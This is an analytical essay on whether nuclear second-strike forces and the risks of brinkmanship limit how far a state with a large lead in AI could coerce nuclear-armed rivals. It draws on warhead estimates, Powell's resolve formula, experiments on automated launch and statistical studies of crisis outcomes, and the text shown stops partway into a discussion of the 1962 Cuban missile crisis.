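# Nuclear deterrence as a limit on what an AI lead can coerce

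## Second-strike forces and why they may limit an AI leader

Nuclear deterrence is the use of a nuclear threat to stop another state from doing something, above all from attacking. For more than seventy years it has limited what strong states can do to weaker ones that have nuclear weapons. A state with a large lead over its rivals in artificial intelligence (an "AI leader") might become far richer and field far better armies. Its ability to dictate terms to Russia, China or North Korea would still depend largely on whether those states could destroy its cities in retaliation.

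In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination, a "decisive strategic advantage". Nine states have nuclear weapons, so an AI leader that was one of them would need a way to deal with the other eight arsenals before it had such an advantage.

### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence works by convincing an adversary either that its aim is too demanding or uncertain to be worth pursuing, or that the punishment will outweigh the gain, as former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani explained in an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment. Compellence is the use of a threat to make someone act or give up something they already have. Warning a country not to invade Taiwan is deterrence, while threatening it to make it shut down an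 AI programme is compellence.

The threat of punishment deters only if the weapons would survive an attack. If a country kept all its bombs at one airfield, an enemy could destroy them in a morning, and in a crisis it would have good reason to try. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, removes that temptation. The retaliation has to threaten unacceptable damage, which means more than the attacker's leaders will risk for the stake at issue. That amount varies with the stake and is not a fixed number of cities, since a government might risk nothing for a disputed reef and a great deal for its own survival. When two states can each do this to the other, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction.

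States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening, moving or hiding them. The United States relies on a nuclear triad of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. The missiles sit in hardened silos at known positions. The submarines can stay underwater for months, where radar cannot detect them. The bombers can disperse or take off before an attack arrives. Russia and China also have mobile launchers, large trucks that carry and fire missiles and survive by moving and hiding. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in the 80,000 Hours interview he gave with Lalwani that Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles on their highways.

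Because the forces are protected in different ways, an attacker must defeat every kind of protection at once, and a single miss could be ruinous. An American ballistic missile submarine has 20 missiles in service. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that each carries an average of four or five warheads, or roughly 90 per submarine.

Nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that this ability, not just their explosive power, made the weapons revolutionary. His argument appears in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Before 1945, a country without strong allies was about as safe as its own army could make it, and the army depended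 on population and industry. North Korea has a tiny economy, 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, so it would then have been nearly helpless against a determined great power. Fearon thinks its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and he adds that American superiority has not made the regime stop building them.

North Korea is an imperfect test of whether nuclear weapons prevent conquest. Seoul lies within easy reach of its conventional missiles, as Fearon notes, and the regime had already lasted half a century, with Chinese help, before its first nuclear test in 2006. But the argument does not depend on this case alone. If relative wealth no longer decides whether one state can conquer another, an economic boom from AI would not let the AI leader conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

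### The nine arsenals

The nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, according to the regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). About 9,745 of these are in military stockpiles and available for use. The rest, nearly all American or Russian, await dismantlement. Kristensen and Korda (2026) give the same totals in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. They estimate that about 4,012 warheads are on missiles or at air bases, with 2,100 to 2,200 of those on high alert. Governments have been publishing less about their arsenals, so the figures for the smaller and more secretive states are informed guesses.

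| State | Usable warheads | Deployed | Basing | Missile submarines at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers | Yes, mostly near home waters |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Silos, submarines, bombers; some bombs in Europe | Yes, continuously |
| China | 620 | Up to 34 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers | Almost continuously |
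| France | 290 | 280 | Submarines, aircraft | Yes, continuously |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | Submarines only | Yes, at least one at all times |
| India | 190 | About 12 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, submarines | Occasionally |
| Pakistan | 170 | None known | Land-based missiles, aircraft | No; sea-based weapons still in testing |
| Israel | 90 | None known | Land-based missiles, aircraft, possibly submarines | Not publicly known |
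| North Korea | 60 | None known | Land-based missiles | No known patrols |

A country's ability to launch a second strike depends less on how many warheads it has than on where it normally keeps them. Pakistan keeps its warheads in central storage, apart from its missiles, and India does the same with nearly all of its warheads. A warhead in a depot is safe only if the enemy does not know about the depot or if its owner moves it in time. Britain, by contrast, has no land-based or air-launched nuclear weapons and puts about 40 warheads on each submarine, so its whole deterrent may at times depend on one submarine staying hidden.

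China still stores the great majority of its warheads away from their launchers, but the US Defense Department believes that it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. China is also building an early-warning system that would allow it to launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before the warheads land. Kristensen and Korda read the new deployments as an effort to strengthen China's second strike.

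Nuclear-armed rivals therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to disarm. An attack with a fair chance of disarming North Korea could fail by a wide margin against Russia.

### What is left of arms control

The long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia now have no treaty limit for the first time since 1972. The last treaty, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not. It also provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

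In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one more year. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says Donald Trump rejected the offer, but the same organisation's treaty factsheet says the United States did not respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* records that, after the treaty expired, Russian officials said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, but neither country can send inspectors to check.

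On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way negotiations on cuts, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. A few more limited arrangements survive between Washington and Moscow. In June 2026, the Russian foreign ministry said the hotlines still worked and both sides still observed some agreements on strategic stability, according to a Moscow news report, Москва 24's *В МИД РФ заявили, что горячие линии между Россией и США продолжают* (2026).

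The expiry matters for AI because a state that began to doubt its deterrent could now enlarge it without breaking a treaty. Both countries hold reserve warheads that they could add to existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two deployed arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded everything it could, though it thinks a full loading is highly unlikely. Loading the bombers would take days or weeks, while loading the submarines would take many months.

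### The argument in premises

The case that nuclear weapons limit what an AI lead can coerce runs roughly like this:

1. A nuclear-armed rival can keep enough weapons safe from any attack to destroy several of the AI leader's cities.
2. The AI leader's government would not accept that loss for anything short of its own country's survival.
3. The rival would sooner risk nuclear war than give up a vital interest, such as its home territory or the survival of its regime, and the AI leader knows this.
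4. Therefore even a very large lead in AI cannot compel a nuclear-armed rival to give up a vital interest.

Writers often leave premise 3 unstated, but the argument needs it, because a state's nuclear weapons protect it very little if nobody believes it would fire them. The premise also explains why nuclear theorists treat a crisis between nuclear-armed states as a contest of resolve more than of strength. The conclusion covers only the vital interests of nuclear-armed states. It leaves open what an AI leader could do about their lesser interests, or to states without nuclear weapons.

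Fearon, Edward Geist, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the limit will probably hold. Fearon argues that a disarming first strike, which destroys or disables a rival's whole nuclear force, would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right. He says no leader could learn the odds beforehand, because nobody can rehearse such an operation. He adds that even a rival without advanced AI could use countermeasures such as decoys and nuclear devices smuggled into the attacker's country. Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Fearon's summary, Geist argues that it may be impossible for any computer, however good, to merge data from many sensors well enough to find every weapon. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more tentative. They expect states to answer each advance with a countermeasure, but Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a very fast takeoff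 in AI capability "could really change the calculus".

The most direct opponents reject premise 1. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could find submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage weapons with swarms of tiny drones and greatly improve missile defence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took the danger seriously enough in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) to expect rivals to sabotage a leading AI project before it matured. The analyst Pimpale also holds that AI could defeat a retaliatory force. Partial success might be enough for an AI leader. If AI cut the expected retaliation from fifty cities to one and helped the country recover quickly, a government might start to think the damage bearable, which would weaken premise 2 too.

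Other writers accept the premises but look for ways around the conclusion. An AI leader could press its nuclear rivals on matters they would not risk a war over, or coerce states that have no nuclear weapons. It could also give up coercion and rely on economic growth. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought has asked whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Fearon partly agrees with these writers. He accepts that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear-armed opponent, if that opponent cared less about it.

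Much of the disagreement over premise 1 is about what one may assume about future AI. Fearon objects that if writers may credit it with any power that physics permits, every defence fails by hypothesis and there is little left to discuss. He would rather ask what even a superintelligence could not do, such as foresee an attack route that a general picks by tossing a coin in a private room. That is a fair question, but it settles less than he suggests. An AI that cannot predict a coin toss might still find missile trucks, and Winter-Levy concedes that AI might produce methods nobody can anticipate now.

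Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument also depends on rivals having enough time to respond. Aschenbrenner, however, expects superintelligence to compress decades of military progress into a few years, so a lagging rival would still be defending itself with the forces it had at the start.

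## How the risk of nuclear war limits coercion

Suppose for now that the AI leader cannot disarm a rival's second-strike force. Each side can then destroy the other's cities, so a threat by either to start a nuclear war looks like a bluff. Yet nuclear-armed states do threaten one another, and sometimes one of them gives way. The standard explanation is that the outcome depends mainly on how much danger each side will accept over the issue in dispute, and only slightly on wealth or weapons technology.

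### Why compelling is harder than deterring

An AI leader that wants to dictate terms has to compel its rivals, which is harder than deterring them. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, attributed the difficulty to who must move first. A driver who parks across a road deters oncoming drivers by leaving them to choose between stopping and crashing. To make the parked driver move, an oncoming driver has to be going too fast to stop, and has to reach that speed early enough for the parked driver to start the engine and get out of the way.

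A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep delaying. The coercer must also say how much it wants. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" doesn't specify how far. If Washington demanded that China stop advanced AI work, it would have to say whether that covered chip factories, or a university laboratory with a few hundred processors. China could not comply overnight even if it wanted to, and inspectors would need time to verify compliance.

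Choosing a punishment is also harder for a compellent threat. A deterrent threat can involve damage far out of proportion to what it protects, because it isn't carried out if it works. But a target often doesn't believe a compellent threat until the punishment begins, so the coercer needs a punishment that it can itself bear until the target gives in. This rules out a nuclear attack on a state that can retaliate.

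Kennedy faced these difficulties in October 1962, after American warnings had failed to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. The naval blockade he chose could not remove the missiles, but once the ships were in place, the navy could wait, and Moscow had to decide whether its freighters would turn around. Schelling thought it fortunate that a compellent threat was available that could, somewhat like a deterrent one, be left in place until the other side acted. The Soviet retreat was still plain to everyone, because Moscow could hardly claim that it had been about to take its missiles home anyway. By contrast, it never had to admit that NATO had deterred it from invading Western Europe, since it could say it had never meant to invade.

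The target must also believe that giving way will end the demands. A promise not to shoot if you move back a mile gives you little reason to move if you expect the next demand to be for a second mile. The political scientist Reid Pauly argues in *The Art of Coercion* that the more credible a coercer makes its threats, the less credible its promise to hold back if the target complies. He calls this the assurance dilemma. He finds that strong states succeed in only a third of their attempts at coercion, and that they often fail because the target expects punishment whatever it does. He studies efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran.

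A large AI lead would probably make the dilemma worse. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* links the credibility of a coercer's assurances to its power and its reputation for restraint. If a rival gave up its AI programme, it would be weaker when the next demand came, the leader would be stronger, and no court could hold the leader to its assurances.

### Threats that leave something to chance

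Even a well-designed demand needs a believable threat behind it. Schelling's solution, in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government can threaten to do something that might start a nuclear war by accident, such as putting its forces on alert or fighting a small war near the rival's border, instead of threatening to start one on purpose. Governments never fully control a crisis, because a commander may misread an order or a radar may show missiles that are not there.

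Both sides share this danger. At each moment, either can back down or hold on a little longer, hoping the other will become too frightened to continue. Strategists call this contest brinkmanship, though it need not be as reckless as the name suggests. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2003) points out that leaders may hate raising the risk but do it anyway because they hate backing down more. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that senior officials in the Cuban missile crisis thought nuclear war could come without anyone deciding to start it, and accepted some risk of that.

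### How much risk a state will run

Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of nuclear attack that it would run in order to prevail. In the simplest version, winning is worth V, nuclear disaster is worth −D, and backing down is worth zero. If a state stands firm while the risk of disaster is r, it wins V with probability 1 − r and suffers D with probability r. Its expected payoff is

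(1 − r)V − rD = V − r(V + D)

Standing firm beats backing down as long as this is above zero, which means as long as

r < V / (V + D)

Now let D be 1,000 for both sides. Suppose the coercer wants to replace its rival's government with a friendlier one and values that at 10, while the defender, the current government, values its survival at 500. The coercer will tolerate a risk of up to 10/1,010, or about 1 percent, and the defender will tolerate up to 500/1,500, or about 33 percent. The coercer should therefore give up first, once the risk passes 1 percent, because the defender values the outcome fifty times as much, even though their weapons are equally destructive.

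These figures are upper limits. States would usually run much less risk, because a little more risk only slightly raises the chance that the other side backs down first. In one of Powell's examples, a state has a resolve of 10 percent and thinks its opponent's resolve is equally likely to be higher or lower. It ends up running a risk of about 1.5 percent.

Powell's own formula is (w + s)/(w + d), where w is the gain from prevailing, s the loss from submitting and d the loss from disaster. The simple version sets s at zero, but a president who has publicly promised success will lose something by backing down. If the coercer would lose 20 by submitting, its limit rises from 1 percent to 30/1,010, or about 3 percent.

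Both versions treat nuclear war as one event with a fixed amount of harm, though a single bomb would do far less harm than a full exchange. They also treat a government as one person with fixed stakes who can value a regime and a city on the same scale. Each side chooses only when to quit, whereas real governments can also raise or lower the danger during a crisis. Nobody can measure V or D, so the numbers illustrate how the terms interact but cannot be used to predict a crisis.

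Still, D is large even when the rival has few weapons. Powell cites an estimate that one 20-kiloton bomb, about the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki, would kill 40,000 people and injure another 40,000 in a sparsely populated city without civil defence. Few foreign policy goals are worth more than a small risk of such losses.

### Wrestling matches and auctions

Powell likens brinkmanship to an auction in which states bid with risk. The side willing to bid higher wins, but both must run the risk set by the lower bid, since the crisis lasts until the lower bidder quits. A state that knows it will lose the auction has no reason to enter, because even a losing bid could end in catastrophe. So when both sides know who cares more, no crisis takes place. Powell concludes that a small nuclear state can generally deter the United States from overthrowing its regime, because the regime will run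 greater risks to stay in power than the United States will to remove it.

Fearon uses the same idea against the claim that AI will undo the nuclear revolution. In his chapter in Kreps et al., he compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger party can throw the weaker even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares conflict after nuclear weapons to an auction, because a state that is losing on the battlefield can still use its missiles to raise the bid. The balance of interests therefore becomes at least as important as the balance of conventional power.

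North Korea is again his main case. Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than the United States, China or South Korea cares about ending his family's rule, however rich or well armed those countries are. Winter-Levy made a similar point about Russia in his 80,000 Hours interview. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia can always raise the risk of escalation over issues it cares about enough.

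North Korea supports one half of Fearon's argument better than the other. Nobody has invaded, as the auction would predict, but the assurance dilemma explains the regime's refusal to disarm just as well as the auction does. Pauly notes in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* that denuclearisation is a compellent goal. A regime that gave up its weapons would have little left with which to punish a broken promise. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its ruler. So American pressure on Pyongyang might well have failed even if Kim's resolve had been ordinary.

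### Where an AI lead enters the formula

An AI lead matters in this contest only if it changes V, D or what each side knows about the other. The formula has no term for national income or the number of drones a country can build.

An AI lead could most directly help the coercer by lowering its D, the harm it would suffer from retaliation. The coercer could then run more risk, though in the worked example its D would have to fall from 1,000 to 20 before it would accept as much risk as the defender, 33 percent. There is less room to raise the defender's D, because the existing arsenal could already destroy the country and more warheads would add little to its fears.

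The stakes could also change. A government that thought a rival's AI project would soon threaten its survival would value stopping it at far more than 10. The rival would probably think the same about losing the project, so V would rise for both. A very rich AI leader might do better by paying for compliance. Suppose it offers the defender benefits worth 300. The defender then stands firm only if 500(1 − r) − 1,000r is more than 300, so its limit drops from 33 percent to about 13 percent. That is still far more than the coercer will risk, and the defender has to trust the leader to pay.

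Better information is a more doubtful advantage. The leader might use AI to analyze a rival's communications and learn which demands the rival would quietly concede, and could then press those. But when a demand threatened the rival's vital interests, the same intelligence would mostly confirm that the rival would refuse. Fearon also doubts that any AI could predict whether a particular war would turn nuclear, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe.

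Fearon's contrast between wrestling and auctions may be too sharp, though. Standard accounts of brinkmanship give military strength almost no role, but Powell noted in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) that this is largely an assumption. In some real crises, using more force improved a state's military position but also raised the danger of escalation. Powell built this trade-off into a model and found that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side.

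An AI lead could ease the trade-off between what a state can gain by coercion and the nuclear risk it must run. If the leading state's drones could seize a disputed island in a few hours with hardly any casualties, that state would gain more for the same risk, and the defender would have to choose whether to escalate after the island was already lost. This would help little against a regime fighting for its survival, but it could matter a good deal when the stakes are lower.

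The auction also assumes that neither side can gain by firing first. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) treats brinkmanship as one of four models of a nuclear crisis, each suited to different circumstances. If AI made a disarming strike look feasible, the leader might be tempted to strike, and the rival might fire early for fear of losing its weapons. A contest of patience would then be a poor description of the crisis.

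### When leaders misjudge each other

All this assumes that leaders have some idea of how much their opponents care, but they often don't. Pauly and McDermott, writing on the psychology of brinkmanship, stress that leaders differ in their tolerance for risk and their emotional self-control. *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics* (Lauren Sukin and Samuel Seitz, 2026) argues that public attitudes also affect credibility, especially in democracies. A state with an AI lead may be unusually prone to misjudgment. A model of crisis bargaining in *A Bargaining Theory* implies that greater military power tempts coercers to make riskier demands, which fail more often.

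A sensible government could blunder by misjudging its rival. Suppose the coercer again has V = 10 and is 90 percent sure that its rival will back down by the time the risk of disaster reaches half a percent. It pushes that far because the expected gain is about 9 and the expected loss is 5. If the rival in fact values the stake at 500, it does not back down, and the coercer has run a 1-in-200 chance of nuclear war and gained nothing.

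Powell's theory already allows for such mistakes, since it treats uncertainty about resolve as the cause of crises. This overconfidence makes war more likely but does not make a determined rival give in. Uncertainty can also protect the defender, because a coercer that suspects it faces a tough opponent will press less hard.

The reply is weaker when the defender is the one who is mistaken. A government that wrongly believed AI had exposed all its submarines might concede something it could have kept. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. An AI leader might therefore gain from a reputation for being able to disarm its rivals, at least until one of them called its bluff.

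The calm of the later Cold War may be a poor guide to how often such errors would occur. Powell quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who thought the early Cold War less reassuring because each side had not yet learned from the crises over Berlin and Cuba how far it could go. A sudden AI lead would also raise disputes in which nobody had tested those limits.

### Handing the launch decision to a machine

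*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that governments may be tempted to automate nuclear launch if they fear their threats will look like bluffs. A computer would carry out a suicidal launch unless someone had programmed it not to. Automation therefore works as a commitment device, making a threat more believable by removing the leader's chance to back down.

The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear launch with a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who made the final choice. Moscow meant the system to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz worry more about a state that uses full automation to deter others from responding to its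 own attack.

*Delegating Destruction* (2026) tests the idea in three survey experiments. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. Western intelligence confirms that the system is on.

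| Sample | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it reduce support for crossing Putin's red line? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 UK citizens, 2024, with milder wording | Yes | No statistically significant effect |
| 117 UK Members of Parliament, 2024 | No; about 39 percent in both versions | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

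In the first experiment, 20 percent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. Between 42 and 47 percent still supported crossing it. The citizens in that sample also rated an accidental launch over 13 points more likely under automation, but the Members of Parliament saw no significant difference.

The politicians' answers are puzzling, because automation made them more willing to back down without making the threat more credible to them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have expected an unprecedented threat to give them a better excuse for backing down. In the article where they issue the warning, Schwartz and Horowitz say that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, which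 leaves out the difference between the samples.

In a real crisis, the hard part would be convincing the other side that the system was on and that nobody could override it, but respondents in the experiments were simply told that both were true. The experiments also provide little evidence about compellence, since Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that one could read Putin's threat as either deterrence or compellence. They do suggest that automation can shift opinion somewhat, even among people who would have a say.

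A country does not need to lead in AI to use this device, since the Soviet Union built most of it with Cold War electronics. A lagging state could use automation to make its deterrent threats more believable to an AI leader, but it would be taking a terrible risk. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that was not happening. Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command. A fully automated system would have no officer to catch such an error, and it would give an AI leader with superior hackers a single, valuable target.

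## Whether nuclear superiority wins crises

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, starts from brinkmanship theory but thinks that the number of warheads matters as well as the stakes. He argues in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that the state with the larger arsenal would fare less badly in a nuclear war than its opponent, and so will run greater risks. In Powell's formula, the superior state has a smaller D. If Kroenig is right, a better arsenal would give an AI leader some leverage over a nuclear-armed rival even if the leader could not escape retaliation altogether.

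Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann take the opposite view. They accept that nuclear weapons deter, but think the weapons are poor tools for compellence because a threat to launch a nuclear attack for political gain is hard to believe. Both camps have tested their claims on the crises since 1945 and reached opposite conclusions.

### What each study counted

Most of the statistical work uses the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which lists crises and records whether each state achieved its goals. The usual unit of analysis is the dyad, a pair of opposing states, so one crisis can supply several observations.

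*Winning with the Bomb* (Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, 2009) found that nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail in crises against opponents without nuclear weapons, and that these crises were shorter than those between two non-nuclear states. When both sides had nuclear weapons, the advantage shrank or disappeared.

Kroenig studied only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, reports that superior states were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. Taken literally, this means the inferior side had less than a one-in-ten chance of achieving its goals.

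Sechser and Fuhrmann counted threats instead of crises. They used the Militarized Compellent Threats dataset, which lists demands that a state backed with a threat of force, and counted a threat as successful if the target complied. Threats by nuclear-armed states worked no better than threats by other states, and a larger arsenal did not help against a nuclear-armed target. This contradicts the common expectation, which they set out in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. Leaders are expected to give way to a nuclear power because few issues short of national survival are worth a nuclear attack. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result by saying that nuclear states rarely have major interests at stake when they make demands, tend to have conventional forces that could enforce those demands, and would face an enormous backlash if they used a nuclear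 weapon.

Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin objected to treating any lead as superiority. Kroenig's test counts a state as superior whether it has 1.1 times or fifty times as many warheads as its rival. In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (2023), they chose a minimum ratio, dropped every crisis that fell below it, and compared how often the stronger and weaker sides won the rest. They then repeated this for every possible minimum ratio.

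Fanlo and Sukin reproduce Kroenig's finding only when a lead of a single warhead counts as superiority, according to Sukin's summary for the Carnegie Endowment, *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023). Once the stronger side has at least twice as many weapons, the advantage disappears. At eighteen to one or more, the weaker state deterred its adversary 82 percent of the time, and at fifty to one the stronger state always failed. Sukin gave the American lead over China at the time as eighteen to one. On 2026 estimates of usable warheads, it is about six to one, still well above the two-to-one ratio at which Fanlo and Sukin stop finding any benefit.

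In their draft paper *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser counted only cases in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened, in words or through visible military moves, to use a nuclear weapon if the demand was refused. They found ten such threats since 1945, in nine disputes, and judged that three plausibly worked.

| Study | Cases | Success means | Result | Chief weakness |
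|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 dyads with at least one nuclear state, in 36 crises, 1945–2000 | The state prevailed in the crisis | Nuclear states do better against non-nuclear ones | Very few of the crises involved a nuclear threat |
| Kroenig | 52 dyads of nuclear states, in 20 crises | The state achieved its basic goals | Superior side over ten times more likely to succeed | Any numerical lead counts as superiority |
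| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 50 threats by nuclear states, in 39 disputes | The target complied | Ten successes, a rate no better than that of other states | Most of the threats were purely conventional |
| Fanlo and Sukin | Crises between nuclear states, to 2010 | The state achieved the goals it began with | No benefit from a large lead | Few crises were very lopsided |
| Downes and Glaser | Ten nuclear threats, in nine disputes | The target complied, plausibly because of the threat | Three successes | Ten cases, some of them borderline |

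### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. By Downes and Glaser's count, only about nine of Kroenig's 52 dyads (17 percent) and about five of Beardsley and Asal's 79 (6 percent) contain a nuclear compellent threat. The share is similarly low in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, at six of 50, though they say that their statistics don't test nuclear threats. The crisis data also include the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, in which, according to Downes and Glaser, neither superpower made a compellent demand or a nuclear threat.

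Kroenig's side can answer that nuclear weapons influence every crisis between states that have them, even when nobody mentions them. In 1979, for example, Moscow already knew that the United States had the bomb. That is reasonable, but it makes the results much harder to interpret. If the weapons were only in the background, the state with more of them may have won for some other reason.

Scholars also disagree about who won. At Suez in 1956, the Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin sent Britain and France letters hinting at rocket attacks unless they withdrew their forces from Egypt. Both withdrew, and the dataset that Sechser and Fuhrmann used lists Suez among its successful threats. Downes and Glaser count the Soviet threat as a failure because Britain and France very likely left for other reasons. Fanlo and Sukin's data record the same crisis as an American victory over the Soviet Union, since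 Washington headed off a Soviet intervention. Downes and Glaser have only ten cases, so counting Suez as a success would raise their success rate from 30 to 40 percent.

Leaders' own accounts don't prove that nuclear threats worked. Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later said that nuclear threats had helped bring China to terms in the Korean War. Downes and Glaser found no convincing evidence for any of the supposed ways of delivering the threat, and they left the case out of their study.

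Counting warheads is a crude measure of nuclear advantage. David Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, points out that the counts leave out other parts of a state's nuclear capability, as well as what leaders believe about the balance. His archival and interview evidence shows that American and Soviet leaders judged the balance inconsistently and subjectively. A leader who doesn't think he is behind won't act as if he is, even if he has fewer warheads. When Logan re-ran two of the statistical studies with other measures of the balance, the results changed.

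The samples are also smaller than they look. Kroenig's 52 dyads come from 20 crises, and one crisis can supply several dyads when allies face the same opponent. The Berlin crisis of 1961 set the Soviet Union against both the United States and Britain, but Khrushchev did not make a separate decision for each. Fanlo and Sukin adjusted their statistics for this and also ran a version treating allies as a single side. They also tried six ways of coding the outcomes, and a large lead conferred no advantage in any of them. Even so, their result for a fifty-to-one lead can draw on only a few crises.

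The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* rejects the statistical approach altogether because it treats singular events as interchangeable data points. The paper notes that at least one crisis could have gone nuclear if a single person had decided differently, in which case nobody would now be coding it as a win. This objection is strongest against precise estimates like Kroenig's tenfold advantage and weaker against the modest claim that large arsenals have not reliably produced concessions, which one can check by reading through the cases.

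Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between crises rather than error. If crises follow different logics, as *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* argues, the estimated effect of superiority should depend on which cases a researcher includes.

### The crises that never happened

A subtler problem is that states choose which crises to enter. Suppose a superior state makes demands on ten weaker rivals. Seven care little about the issue and concede before the dispute becomes what a scholar would call a crisis. The other three care enough to resist, and all three succeed. A crisis dataset would include only the superior state's three failures, although it got its way with seven of the ten rivals.

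Fanlo and Sukin find that a large nuclear lead is associated with failure in crises, and they explain this by which disputes become crises. A vastly weaker state risks annihilation, so it will give in early unless giving in would also threaten its existence. When a crisis does begin, the weaker side is therefore likely to be fighting for its survival. The finding does not mean that extra warheads cause failure, and a state could not improve its bargaining position by scrapping some.

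Fearon developed a general version of this argument in the 1990s. Each side weighs the visible balances of forces and interests before it enters a crisis, so once both have escalated, those balances don't help predict who will back down. The outcome depends on what the two sides learn about each other during the crisis.

Superiority could therefore be winning concessions that do not appear in the data. Downes and Glaser doubt that this has happened often. They argue that a state would not expect a nuclear threat over a minor issue, so any concession made before a threat would have to be a major one, and historians would have noticed it. They know of no example. The target would also do better to wait, because the threat might never come, and if it did, the target could usually still concede.

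This answer works better for dramatic concessions than for small ones, because historians cannot easily detect a base that a government decided not to build or a protest it decided not to send. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (2023) offers some indirect evidence, as it examines whether the nuclear balance affects who starts crises. Its findings held under several measures of the balance and count against the view that superiority brings benefits.

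*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) makes an exception for surprise. A target that did not expect a nuclear threat did not weigh the nuclear balance before entering the dispute, so it had no chance to stay out on that basis. The threat forces it to reconsider, and a large nuclear advantage should then help the coercer. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is partly such a case.

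### Cuba in 1962

The Cuban missile crisis seems to be the best single piece of evidence that nuclear superiority wins crises. The Soviet arsenal was about an eighth the size of the American one. The United States blockaded Cuba and moved its forces to DEFCON 2, its second-highest alert level, before Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kroenig's theory predicts this outcome when the superior side is willing to run more risk.

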